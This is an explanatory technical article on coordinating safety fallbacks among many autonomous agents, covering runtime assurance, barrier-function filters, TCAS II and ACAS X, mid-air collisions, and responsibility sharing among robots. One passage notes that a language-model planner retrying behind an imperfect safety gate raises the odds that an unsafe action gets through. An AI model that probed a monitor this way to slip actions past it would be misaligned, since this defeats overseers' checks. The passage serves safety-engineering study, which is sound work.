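# Coordinating fallback interventions among many interacting autonomous agents

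## What is a fallback, and why can one agent's depend on another's?

A fallback is an action or plan that replaces an agent's normal behaviour when that behaviour might be unsafe. A self-driving car can steer to the side of the road and stop. A drone can fly to the closest emergency landing place. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so a swarm of them might fly in circles that do not intersect until a human has time to step in. All three examples come from *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). Unlike the other two fallbacks, circling is safe for one aircraft only if the rest keep out of its circle.

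Much of the theory of fallbacks concerns a single machine. But aircraft, drones, spacecraft and robotaxis now operate in large numbers, and so do AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model and tools to take actions over many steps. They share airspace, roads, computers or the attention of the same human staff, so one agent's fallback may be safe only if the others do something compatible with it.

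### Overriding a controller that nobody has verified

Runtime assurance means checking a system while it operates and overriding its normal controller when safety is at risk. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

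The primary controller pursues the task but is not trusted to be safe. In the F-16 it was the pilot, and elsewhere it may be a neural network. A monitor compares the machine's state and the proposed action with a safety limit, and when the limit is near, a backup controller takes over. The F-16's backup is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull at 5 g. Its designers preferred one simple response to a path optimized for each emergency. They could verify the manoeuvre beforehand, and pilots already knew it from training.

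Engineers then have a smaller safety argument to make. They have to verify the monitor and the backup, but they can alter the primary controller, or make it far more complicated, without repeating that work. This is attractive for learned components that change every few months. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) observe that developers now place learned policies and language-model planners behind such gates, and they work out when the safety guarantee depends on the gate alone. It does not in one common design, where the planner tries another action after each rejection. Suppose the gate wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time and all the planner's candidates are unsafe. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. Certifying the whole set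 of permitted actions at once solves this problem, because the guarantee then holds however the planner picks from the set.

### What makes a state safe

In runtime assurance, a state is safe if, starting from it, the machine can stay within its limits forever with the brakes, engines and steering it actually has. A state can be unsafe even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still within its limits, but no driver could keep it from hitting the wall.

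For the same reason, a monitor cannot check only the next step. Suppose a robot is moving at 2 m/s towards a wall, can brake at 1 m/s², and checks its position ten times a second. At 0.5 m from the wall, it predicts that it will be 0.3 m away at the next check, so it carries on. At 0.1 m it predicts a collision and brakes, but it still hits the wall at about 1.95 m/s. Stopping from 2 m/s takes $v^2/2a = 2$ m, so the collision became inevitable once the robot was less than 2 m from the wall. Mehmood and colleagues make the general point that physical systems have inertia, and by the time the next state looks bad it may be too late to correct.

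A monitor must check within a fraction of a second that the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For simple machines, engineers compute the whole region of safe states in advance, as with the 2 m rule above. For complicated ones, this takes too much computation, so the monitor simulates the fallback during operation instead. It works out where the proposed action would put the machine one step later and simulates the backup controller from there. If the simulated machine stays within its limits and ends in a state it can maintain indefinitely, such as a standstill or a holding circle, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over from the present state, since the previous check already showed that it can keep the machine safe from there.

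A short induction proves that this works. The machine starts with a plan that is safe forever, and the monitor replaces it only with another such plan, so a safe plan is available at every step. Mehmood and colleagues use this argument to drop the requirement that the backup controller be verified. If that controller proposes an unsafe plan, or none in time, the machine follows the old plan. A fallback can therefore keep the machine safe without ever running. Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, describe it as a certificate "that continued safety is always within reach".

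All of this depends on a model of how the machine moves. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model, and that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated recovery gets longer. When a machine operates among others, the model has to include those other machines too.

### Switching and filtering

There are two main ways to intervene, and the older is to switch from the primary controller to a backup. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) set out an early form of the Simplex architecture, meant to let engineers upgrade control software on a running system even if the new module contained errors. Crenshaw (2008) credits Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" with the general idea of switching between a high-performance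 controller and a high-assurance one. A monitor lets the primary controller run until the machine is about to leave its safe region, then hands control to the backup.

Designers must also decide when the backup hands control back. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, so the machine may switch rapidly between controllers near the boundary, which engineers call chatter. A latched switch leaves the backup in charge until a separate release condition holds. The F-16 system stays latched until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other designs wait until a human operator has assessed the problem or supervised a computer restart. The choice matters more in a group, because a latched machine remains an obstacle to its neighbours until it is released, and many machines may wait for the same operator.

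The newer method is a safety filter, which changes a proposed action as little as possible to make it safe. Most filters use a barrier function $h(x)$, a number computed from the state $x$ that is zero or more when the state is safe. The barrier condition limits how fast danger may be approached: the margin $h$ may shrink, but the permitted rate of shrinking falls to nothing as the margin does. As a formula,

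$$\dot h(x,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $u$ is the action, $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes under that action, and $\alpha$ is any strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. At every step the filter picks, from the actions that satisfy this inequality, the one closest to what the primary controller asked for.

In the example of the robot and the wall, let $d$ be the distance to the wall, and let the margin be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, $h = d - v^2/2a$. Take $\alpha(h) = h$ per second. For a robot moving at 2 m/s, the condition allows it to hold its speed but not accelerate at 4 m from the wall, requires half-strength braking at 3 m, and requires full braking at 2 m. A Simplex switch would do nothing at 4 m or 3 m and would brake fully just before 2 m.

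Whether switching or filtering is better depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and recommend filters for their smoothness, though filters need more computing. By contrast, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a fault of barrier filters. It also counts against them the computing needed to solve an optimization problem at each step, and prefers Simplex where time and computing power are short.

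In every safe state, a filter also needs at least one available action that satisfies the barrier condition. The robot has one, since full braking keeps $h$ constant. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) write in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that engineers often use barrier functions for which nobody has shown that such an action always exists, and that in dense traffic the filter can then have no permissible action.

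### Two robots, and a promise about the other one

When the obstacle is a second robot instead of a wall, the relevant requirement is joint safety, the safety of the whole group's state rather than one agent's. Hobbs and colleagues write such a requirement as a formula for two aircraft in formation, which must never come within 30 m of each other. The formula depends on the positions of both aircraft, but each pilot or computer controls only one.

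Suppose two robots 4 m apart approach head-on at 2 m/s each, and each can brake at 1 m/s². If both brake, each travels 2 m and stops after two seconds, so they just avoid contact. If only one brakes, it would still need 2 m to stop, but the other would travel 4 m in the same two seconds, and together they have only 4 m. They collide after about 1.2 seconds at a closing speed of 2.8 m/s, although one robot carried out its fallback perfectly.

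A rule that counts on both robots braking therefore includes an assumption about what the other robot will do. Working safety rules contain such assumptions, sometimes in a single digit of a formula. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) considers several small spacecraft that inspect a passive one. When an inspector approaches the passive craft, its closing speed must not exceed $\sqrt{2ad}$, where $a$ is the deceleration it can count on and $d$ is the free distance. When it approaches another inspector, the limit is $\sqrt{4ad}$, and the stated reason for the larger factor is that both craft can slow down. With the robots' numbers, the second limit is $\sqrt{4 \times 1 \times 4} = 4$ m/s, exactly their closing speed, so they meet it with no margin. The first limit would be about 2.8 m/s, which the robots would already exceed.

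Each robot could try not to rely on the other, but it would need more distance. If the other robot keeps coming at 2 m/s, the careful robot has to brake and then reverse until it is backing away at 2 m/s. This takes 8 m, twice the space needed when both cooperate. If the other robot might also speed up at 1 m/s², with no top speed, the gap keeps closing at 4 m/s whatever the careful robot does, and no distance is enough. Some assumption about the others is therefore unavoidable, which leaves the choice of how much to assume and who makes sure that the assumption holds.

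Xu and colleagues' filter for connected cars checks each action against a fallback in which every vehicle brakes to a standstill along its route. They state that the guarantee requires all the vehicles to cooperate and exchange their states and routes over a reliable radio link without delay. It therefore doesn't cover a car with a dead radio, or one from a company that uses a different rule.

The same difficulty arises inside one machine with several controllers. Phan, Yang and colleagues argue in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* that giving each component its own Simplex switch does not secure properties of the whole system. Their example is a ground rover that must never run out of power. When the battery runs low, the mission planner falls back to returning to the last charging station. This is safe only if the navigation component can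 get there within a certain energy budget, which its backup controller guarantees but its normal controller does not. The two components therefore have to switch to their fallbacks together. The proof uses assumptions and guarantees. It shows that the mission planner keeps the rover safe if navigation meets the energy budget, and separately that navigation does meet it.

Separate agents often lack coordination about which safe option to take. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor wide enough for them to pass. They are safe if both move to their own right or both move to their own left. If each robot had a separate list of permitted moves, both lists would include left and right, so one robot could go left while the other went right, and they would collide. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work on this loss of coordination,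 which can occur when engineers split a central safety rule into one rule per agent.

Fallbacks that are sound on their own can interfere with one another in three ways. The moves can be incompatible, as when two machines dodge into the same space or one machine's braking plan assumes that the other will brake too. The machines can block one another, each waiting safely but unable to proceed. Many simultaneous fallbacks can also overload a shared resource, such as a stretch of road, a charging station or the few people who must clear each stopped machine to move again.

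## How do two aircraft avoid dodging into each other?

Since the early 1990s, airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II), which warns pilots when another aircraft is about to come dangerously close and instructs them to climb or descend. If the other aircraft also carries TCAS II, the two units exchange radio messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The system works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, reports that at least 25,000 aircraft carry it.

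The search for such a system became more urgent after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. According to a 2011 booklet from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), engineers first worked on designs that needed no cooperation from other aircraft. One problem they could not overcome was that the two aircraft need a reliable radio link to arrange complementary manoeuvres.

### From a radio query to an instruction

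TCAS II relies on the transponder, the radio an aircraft uses to answer radar. Each TCAS II unit queries nearby transponders up to once a second, and they reply with their aircraft's altitude. The delay of each reply gives the distance $r$, and successive replies give the closing speed $v$. The ratio $\tau = r/v$ estimates the time until the aircraft are closest.

The alarm thresholds depend on altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the unit issues a traffic advisory when $\tau$ falls below 48 seconds and a resolution advisory when it falls below 35, provided the aircraft are also close in altitude or soon will be. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so the alarms come at 12 and 8.75 nautical miles. If one aircraft overtakes another while flying only 20 knots faster, 35 seconds corresponds to about 0.2 nautical miles, which is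 far too close. The unit therefore also applies a minimum distance, which is 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at these altitudes.

A traffic advisory prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it. The resolution advisory is the fallback, and it prescribes a range of vertical speeds. The pilots should begin to respond within five seconds, which in most aircraft means switching off the autopilot and flying by hand.

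The computer simulates both a climb and a descent to choose between them. It assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of g, and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. Suppose the other aircraft is flying level, 200 feet higher and 35 seconds away. Either manoeuvre moves the computer's own aircraft by about 700 feet, so a climb would leave a gap of about 500 feet and a descent about 900. The computer selects the descent, then looks for the gentlest instruction in that direction that still gives the required separation, which is 600 feet at these altitudes. An instruction not to climb would leave only 200 feet, so the computer issues an advisory to descend.

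The unit then sends the other aircraft a restriction, here "do not pass below", and repeats it every second while the advisory lasts. The second unit checks for such a message before choosing an advisory and, if it finds one, considers only upward advisories. EUROCONTROL says the word "coordination" may be misleading, because each unit only announces its intent and does not negotiate. In about 80% of cases, only one aircraft of the pair gets a resolution advisory.

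### When both choose the same direction

The two units usually detect the danger at slightly different moments, so one unit's message arrives before the other has chosen. Occasionally they detect it simultaneously and both choose, say, to climb. Every transponder has its own 24-bit address, and the unit on the aircraft with the higher address detects the clash and reverses its advisory on the next cycle. The address is used for symmetry breaking, which means making two identical units act differently. It has no bearing on which aircraft is better placed to descend.

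The first choice can also go wrong later if the other aircraft manoeuvres unexpectedly. The unit can then increase the required climb or descent rate from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, or reverse the direction. If both units could reverse freely, they might do so at the same time and leave the conflict unresolved. So normally only the aircraft with the lower address may start a reversal, at most once per encounter, and the other has to follow.

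*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) compares this leader-and-follower scheme with one in which the aircraft pool all their measurements and compute the best joint action. The leader-and-follower scheme performs somewhat worse but needs less computing and communication. The paper cites simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both crews respond. The crews' response is important because the computers can coordinate only the advisories.

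### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, describes how a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany at night. Both carried version 7.0 of TCAS II. The controller in Zurich, whose colleague had gone to rest, noticed the conflict too late to preserve the prescribed separation and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then advised the crew to climb.

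The Boeing's unit issued "descend" at 21:34:56, and its crew switched off the autopilot two seconds later. In the Tupolev, according to the timeline in the BFU appendices, one crew member said "It says 'climb'" and another answered "He is guiding us down". The Tupolev kept descending. At 21:35:10 the Boeing's unit called for a faster descent. The crew complied, and at 21:35:19 they reported their "TCAS descent" to Zurich. At 21:35:24 the Tupolev's unit called for a faster climb. Eight seconds later the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

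The two units coordinated correctly and issued opposite advisories. But their messages restricted only the computers, not the controller, who was unaware of either advisory, or the Tupolev's crew, whom the controller told to do the opposite of what TCAS advised. The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. They would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source. If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed away. If both had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

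The BFU also found that the instructions on TCAS from the international aviation body ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory.

A near miss in Japan had already exposed the same problem. On 31 January 2001 a controller instructed a Boeing 747 to descend just as its TCAS called for a climb. The crew descended, and so did the crew of a DC-10, whose TCAS had told them to. Abrupt manoeuvres by sight prevented a collision at the last moment but injured 100 of the 677 people on the two aircraft. EUROCONTROL attributes both events to the software's failure to reverse an advisory when two aircraft were both climbing or both descending within 100 feet of each other's altitude. Observers recorded eight more such cases in European airspace in the five years after Überlingen.

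### What changed afterwards

The rule for pilots is now unambiguous. If an advisory conflicts with a controller's instruction, the FAA booklet tells them to follow the advisory and never to manoeuvre against it. A controller must not contradict an advisory once the crew has reported it, but at Überlingen the report came only 13 seconds before the collision.

In version 7.1 of the software, standardised in 2008, each unit checks whether its own aircraft is following the advisory instead of assuming that it is. If it isn't, the unit uses the aircraft's actual vertical speed in its calculations. In a chase like the one at Überlingen, the aircraft following its advisory now receives a reversal, whatever its address, and the other receives an advisory that matches its current movement. The software allows this from 10 seconds after the first advisory until 4 seconds before the closest approach,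 which would have been a window of 22 seconds at Überlingen.

The new version also replaced the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old announcement always meant that the pilot should slow the climb or descent, but a study had found 15 cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 in which pilots did the opposite.

These corrections spread slowly. Europe did not require version 7.1 on all larger civil aeroplanes until December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. As of April 2025, the United States still allowed older versions in much of its airspace.

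### ACAS X replaces rules with a table

TCAS II extrapolates each flight path in a straight line and applies a large set of if-then rules. Katz and colleagues explain that changing one rule can shift collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. Heavier air traffic has also led to many nuisance alerts. Since 2009 the FAA has funded a successor, ACAS X, whose logic comes from optimization.

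Engineers describe an encounter by a state $s$ with five parts: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until they are no longer separated horizontally. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision and calculates the value of each advisory $a$ in each state:

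$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

$R$ is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty, and $T$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. $T$ accounts for random accelerations by the other aircraft and variable delays by the pilot, whereas TCAS II assumes a delay of exactly five seconds. An onboard table stores the $Q$ values. In flight, the sensors give only a probability $b(s)$ for each state, so the unit averages over the states and picks the advisory with the highest $\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$.

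Some of the resulting behaviour would not have been a rule-writer's first idea. For example, when an intruder is at nearly the same altitude but still some way off, the best action in the table may be to wait, because it is not yet clear which aircraft will end up higher.

The table models the other aircraft as a source of random motion, even if that aircraft carries the same equipment. The software adds coordination afterwards by applying a large penalty to every advisory that conflicts with a restriction it receives, such as "do not climb." ACAS X can therefore use the same coordination scheme as TCAS II. It must do so because the two systems will operate alongside each other for years.

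Many drones cannot climb fast enough to avoid a collision, so the variants for unmanned aircraft also issue turns, which are harder to coordinate. Aircraft that climb or descend to avoid each other should always go in opposite directions. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way (both to their own right, for example), while in an overtaking encounter they should turn opposite ways. The best combination for crossing paths is less clear. ACAS Xu, the variant for larger drones, uses a second optimized table to choose which message to send.

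An intruder that has a transponder but no collision avoidance system cannot take part in this exchange, so the unit chooses alone and watches for movements by the intruder that would defeat its choice. ACAS X can also use radar and camera data to detect gliders and other aircraft without transponders. ACAS Xa, the airliner variant, can use ADS-B to send its restriction to future aircraft that cannot receive the usual coordination signals. ADS-B is the system through which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions. The aircraft can also exchange information on their capabilities, so that one that climbs poorly need not be treated as an equal partner.

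The table below gives each variant's position in April 2025, according to EUROCONTROL.

| Variant | Intended use | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Large aircraft, as successor to TCAS II | Approved for use in Europe since March 2025 |
| ACAS Xo | Add-on to Xa for special cases such as close parallel approaches | Approved with Xa, but without European operating rules |
| ACAS Xu | Unmanned aircraft | Technical standard since December 2020, not approved in Europe |
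| ACAS sXu | Drones with a wingspan under 50 feet | US technical standard since December 2022, not approved in Europe |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | Standard in preparation, due in autumn 2025 |
| ACAS Xp | Light aircraft, relying on ADS-B alone | Possible future system |

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* allowed ACAS Xa and Xo internationally from November 2022. The European Union (2025) accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1, in a regulation that exempts unmanned aircraft from having to carry either. EUROCONTROL wrote in April 2025 that some components still lacked certification and that it was not known when the first equipped aircraft would operate in Europe.

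There is less evidence for ACAS Xa's performance than for TCAS II's. Developers flew 279 scripted encounters and then ran a nine-month flight evaluation across the United States, and both led to corrections. Katz and colleagues report that the developers "dramatically" reduced unwanted alerts. EUROCONTROL expects ACAS Xa to improve safety with fewer unnecessary alerts, but the system has no record of airline service comparable to TCAS's three decades.

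The case for replacing TCAS II became more pressing in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the pilots' union ALPA, reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wants new and existing aircraft to move to ACAS X. But ACAS Xa, like TCAS II, suppresses all resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, partly to avoid sending an aircraft into the ground. A bill in Congress would have the FAA study whether it is feasible to lower such limits in ACAS Xa. The NTSB considers this less than it recommended.

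### Silent aircraft, false messages and a third aircraft

All of this depends on a working transponder. On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet, both with TCAS II, collided at the same altitude over Mato Grosso in Brazil. The Embraer's transponder had stopped without its crew noticing. This hid the jet from the Boeing's TCAS and put the jet's own TCAS on standby, so one fault disabled the protection on both aircraft. All 154 people on the Boeing died. ACAS Xa now sounds an alarm if the transponder unexpectedly goes into standby.

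The scheme also depends on messages being genuine. A unit that receives "do not pass below" complies without replying, so a forged message could rule out half of a crew's options, possibly the better half. A unit must at least check position data, by querying the transponder to confirm an ADS-B report before using it for collision avoidance.

The assumption that encounters involve only two aircraft is the hardest to carry over to large groups. Fewer than 1% of resolution advisories involve several threats. In those cases, TCAS II looks for one manoeuvre that takes the aircraft above or below all the intruders. If there is none, it combines restrictions so that the aircraft passes over one intruder and under another. The FAA concedes that the result may not give the required separation from every intruder.

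Even with several threats, each unit coordinates with one other aircraft at a time, and the pairwise agreements can conflict. In principle, aircraft A could agree to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each pair would have chosen opposite directions, but no three altitudes could satisfy all three agreements. If each aircraft treated its two agreements as "do not climb" and "do not descend", all three would keep flying level towards one another.

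For each intruder $i$, ACAS X looks up a score $Q_i(a)$ for every advisory $a$ in its table, then picks the advisory with the best worst-case score, $\max_a \min_i Q_i(a)$. This rule keeps a distant intruder from outweighing a close one, but each $Q_i$ is still computed as if only two aircraft existed. Katz and colleagues illustrate this limitation with an aircraft that has one intruder on its left and another at the same distance on its right. Turning either way looks equally bad, so the logic selects no manoeuvre.

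## How can agents that control only themselves keep a shared safety rule?

Two aircraft with TCAS II use a short message to agree which one goes up and which goes down. Drones and ground robots with safety filters adjust their speed or acceleration many times a second, often with several others close by. A central computer could calculate all the adjustments together, but the computation and radio traffic grow with the size of the group. Engineers therefore want a limit that each agent can apply to its own action and that keeps the whole group safe.

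### One inequality, two unknown actions

Take two robots that must stay at least 1 m apart, and let the margin $h$ be the gap beyond that metre. Both robots' actions affect how fast the margin changes:

$$\dot h = g_1u_1 + g_2u_2 + d.$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the actions, $g_1$ and $g_2$ measure how strongly each action widens the gap, and $d$ is the change that would occur without any action. A safety filter requires $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$. If $b = d + \alpha(h)$ collects everything that depends only on the present state, the requirement becomes the joint inequality

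$$g_1u_1 + g_2u_2 + b \ \ge\ 0.$$

Robot 1 can compute $b$ from positions and velocities, but it does not know what robot 2 is about to do. In *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) design a drone filter for this situation, in which each drone knows its neighbours' states but not their control inputs.

The usual solution is to divide $b$ between the robots. Each takes a responsibility share, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$. The shares are not negative and sum to one, and each robot restricts its own action so that

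$$g_1u_1 + \theta_1 b \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_2u_2 + \theta_2 b \ge 0.$$

To prove that the joint rule holds, add the two:

$$(g_1u_1 + \theta_1 b) + (g_2u_2 + \theta_2 b) \;=\; g_1u_1 + g_2u_2 + b \;\ge\; 0.$$

The proof does not depend on how the shares were chosen. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) proves the same for rules that involve any number of agents and for shares that change over time. Engineers can therefore set the shares for efficiency, as long as each agent has an action that meets its share. In a crowd, an agent may have no such action.

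### Two robots on a line

Suppose the two robots face each other on a line and each controls its own speed, up to 1 m/s. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be their speeds, with motion towards the other robot counted as positive. If the closing speed must not exceed $h$ m/s, the joint inequality is $u_1 + u_2 \le h$.

With equal shares, each robot may approach at up to $h/2$, which is 0.5 m/s when the margin is 1 m. If both use their full allowance, the margin shrinks by about 63% every second but never reaches zero.

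If robot 1 does not rely on robot 2 at all, it must assume that robot 2 is approaching at 1 m/s, so its own limit is $h - 1$. At a margin of 1 m it may not approach. At 0.5 m its limit is −0.5 m/s, so it must retreat at 0.5 m/s. If robot 2 follows the same rule, both back off and the gap widens at 1 m/s, although a closing speed of 0.5 m/s would have been safe. Two such robots that are both trying to advance end up 2 m apart, twice the required distance.

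### Equal shares and shares by ability

Agents can use equal shares without negotiating, and Zhong and colleagues describe equal shares as a common assumption. Sah and Keshavan equate them with the standard decentralized rule in a much-cited paper by Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations of 50 to 150 drones, between 89% and 98% of the drones reached their destinations without a collision when using an existing equal-share filter. The proof guarantees 100%, but only while every drone can meet its share.

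Equal shares suit robots of equal ability. The same three researchers had dealt with unequal robots a year earlier, in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016). Their robots control acceleration instead of speed, so the margin has to allow for braking. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the robots' maximum accelerations, $s$ the free distance between them and $v$ the closing speed, the margin is

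$$h = \sqrt{2(a_1+a_2)\,s} - v.$$

The square root is the inspecting spacecraft's speed limit of $\sqrt{4ad}$, which counts on both sides braking, adapted to robots that brake unequally hard.

With such a margin, $b$ can be negative, which never happens on the line while the robots are safe. A robot's share of $b$ lets it approach the other robot when $b$ is positive, but requires it to brake when $b$ is negative. When $h$ reaches zero in a head-on approach, the joint inequality requires a total deceleration of $a_1 + a_2$, the most the two robots can produce together. Wang and colleagues therefore set robot 1's share at $a_1/(a_1+a_2)$ and robot 2's at $a_2/(a_1+a_2)$, so that each has to brake as hard as it can.

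They tested this with three small, agile robots that could accelerate at 2 m/s² and a larger one limited to 0.5 m/s². The robots had to swap places across a rectangle. Between an agile robot and the large one, the shares are 80% and 20%. Equal shares would have required 1.25 m/s² from each when the pair needed its combined maximum of 2.5 m/s², more than the large robot could deliver. The small robots turned aside while the large one kept going.

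A robot may not know how hard its neighbour can brake. Wang and colleagues prove that a low estimate is safe, because each robot then does more than its share of the braking. Each robot starts with the lowest plausible value and raises it when it sees the neighbour accelerate harder than that. If both robots overestimated each other, each would leave too much of the braking to the other, and both would brake too late.

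The robots also don't have to agree on how boldly to approach. Each can scale $\alpha$ up or down, and the pair behaves as if it used a weighted average of the two versions. In simulation, a robot with a high setting drove straight to its goal while the other robot went around it. Wang and colleagues compare this to giving an ambulance priority in traffic.

Maximum acceleration is a crude measure of ability for wheeled robots, since a car cannot move sideways. In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the shares according to what each robot can do in its present position. Their five types of robot range from those that can accelerate in any direction to vehicles that can only drive forwards. A robot gets a larger share if it can accelerate strongly back towards its intended motion, because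 it then loses less progress when avoiding others. The filter then calculates how hard each robot can accelerate directly away from the other, and adjusts the split if either robot's share exceeds that.

In a simulation of 30 robots, weighting shares by ability left a robot with no permissible action in 1.9% of control steps, compared with 3.5% under equal shares. Vehicles that can only drive forwards gained the most. Sah and Keshavan tested the same weighting on a different kind of simulated vehicle and found it barely better than equal shares, so the benefit seems to depend on the fleet.

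### Shares by auction

Both robots may change course when one change would have been enough. Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, avoid this by giving one agent of each pair the whole responsibility. Each agent calculates how far it would have to depart from its planned acceleration to satisfy the joint inequality by itself. If $\hat u_1$ is agent 1's planned action and $\bar u_2$ its estimate of what agent 2 will do, its bid is

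$$J_1 = \frac{\max\big(0,\; -b - g_2\bar u_2 - g_1\hat u_1\big)^2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}.$$

An agent's bid is infinite if the acceleration needed to enforce the rule exceeds its limits. Neighbours exchange bids by radio. In each pair, the lower bidder enforces the rule and the other drops it. If neither can enforce it alone, both enforce it until one can do so alone.

The proof does not automatically carry over to the auction, even though shares of 100% and zero also sum to one. An agent with a share of zero must still satisfy $g_2u_2 \ge 0$, so its action must not narrow the gap. The auction frees it from this duty too, so safety now depends on the winner's estimate $\bar u_2$ of the other agent's action. In Autenrieb and Spiller's method, an agent without a radio link assumes that its neighbour does not accelerate, while an agent with one assumes that its neighbour accelerates away as hard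 as the agent itself does. An excused neighbour has no reason to do this.

The first estimate can fail in the line example, where it amounts to assuming that the other robot stands still. Suppose the margin is 0.5 m, robot 1 plans to advance at 0.2 m/s and robot 2 at 1 m/s. If robot 2 stood still, robot 1 could keep to its plan, so it bids zero. Robot 2 would have to slow down by 0.5 m/s, so it bids 0.25. Robot 1 wins and changes nothing, while robot 2 is excused and carries on. They close at 1.2 m/s where the rule allows 0.5, and the margin is gone in less than half a second. The agent with the less threatening plan tends to bid lower, so the auction tends to excuse the more threatening one.

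As a safeguard for this kind of case, Autenrieb and Spiller have agents always enforce the rule against neighbours within a critical zone, regardless of the auction's result. In simulations, groups of 3, 8 and 20 agents kept their distance. The paper does not compare the auction with other ways of sharing.

A sequel, *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026), replaces the auction with a central program that assigns each pair's rule to at least one agent. It also states the missing condition, which is that the group stays safe if an excused agent never accelerates towards the responsible agent harder than that agent has estimated. An excused agent could meet this condition by broadcasting its plan and keeping to it.

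In a simulation of 100 agents in a small area, all of them reached their goals after 7.5 seconds with one-sided responsibility, compared with 22.6 seconds when every agent reacted to every neighbour. However, Autenrieb and colleagues ignored acceleration limits in that test, so it does not show how the scheme performs when agents cannot brake as hard as their assignments require.

### Guarding against everything the others might do

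The cautious robot on the line, which assumed that the other was coming at full speed, relied on nobody's cooperation. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, develop this approach for agents that move in steps, with random disturbances and an imperfectly known model. They use a single $h$ for the whole group, learned from simulated runs, and require that

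$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta h(x^+)}\big] \ \ge\ \kappa\, h(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the present state, $x^+$ the next one, and $\kappa$ a number between 0 and 1. The left side is an average of the next margin that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and the weight grows with $\beta$. The worst-case filter makes each agent look for an action that satisfies this inequality for every combination of actions by the others.

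If even one agent finds such an action, the whole group satisfies the safety condition at that step, whatever the rest do. This guarantee is stronger than any share-based method can provide. But it is hard to achieve with three or more agents, because agent 1 cannot stop agents 2 and 3 from driving into each other. When those two are close together, agent 1's search has no solution.

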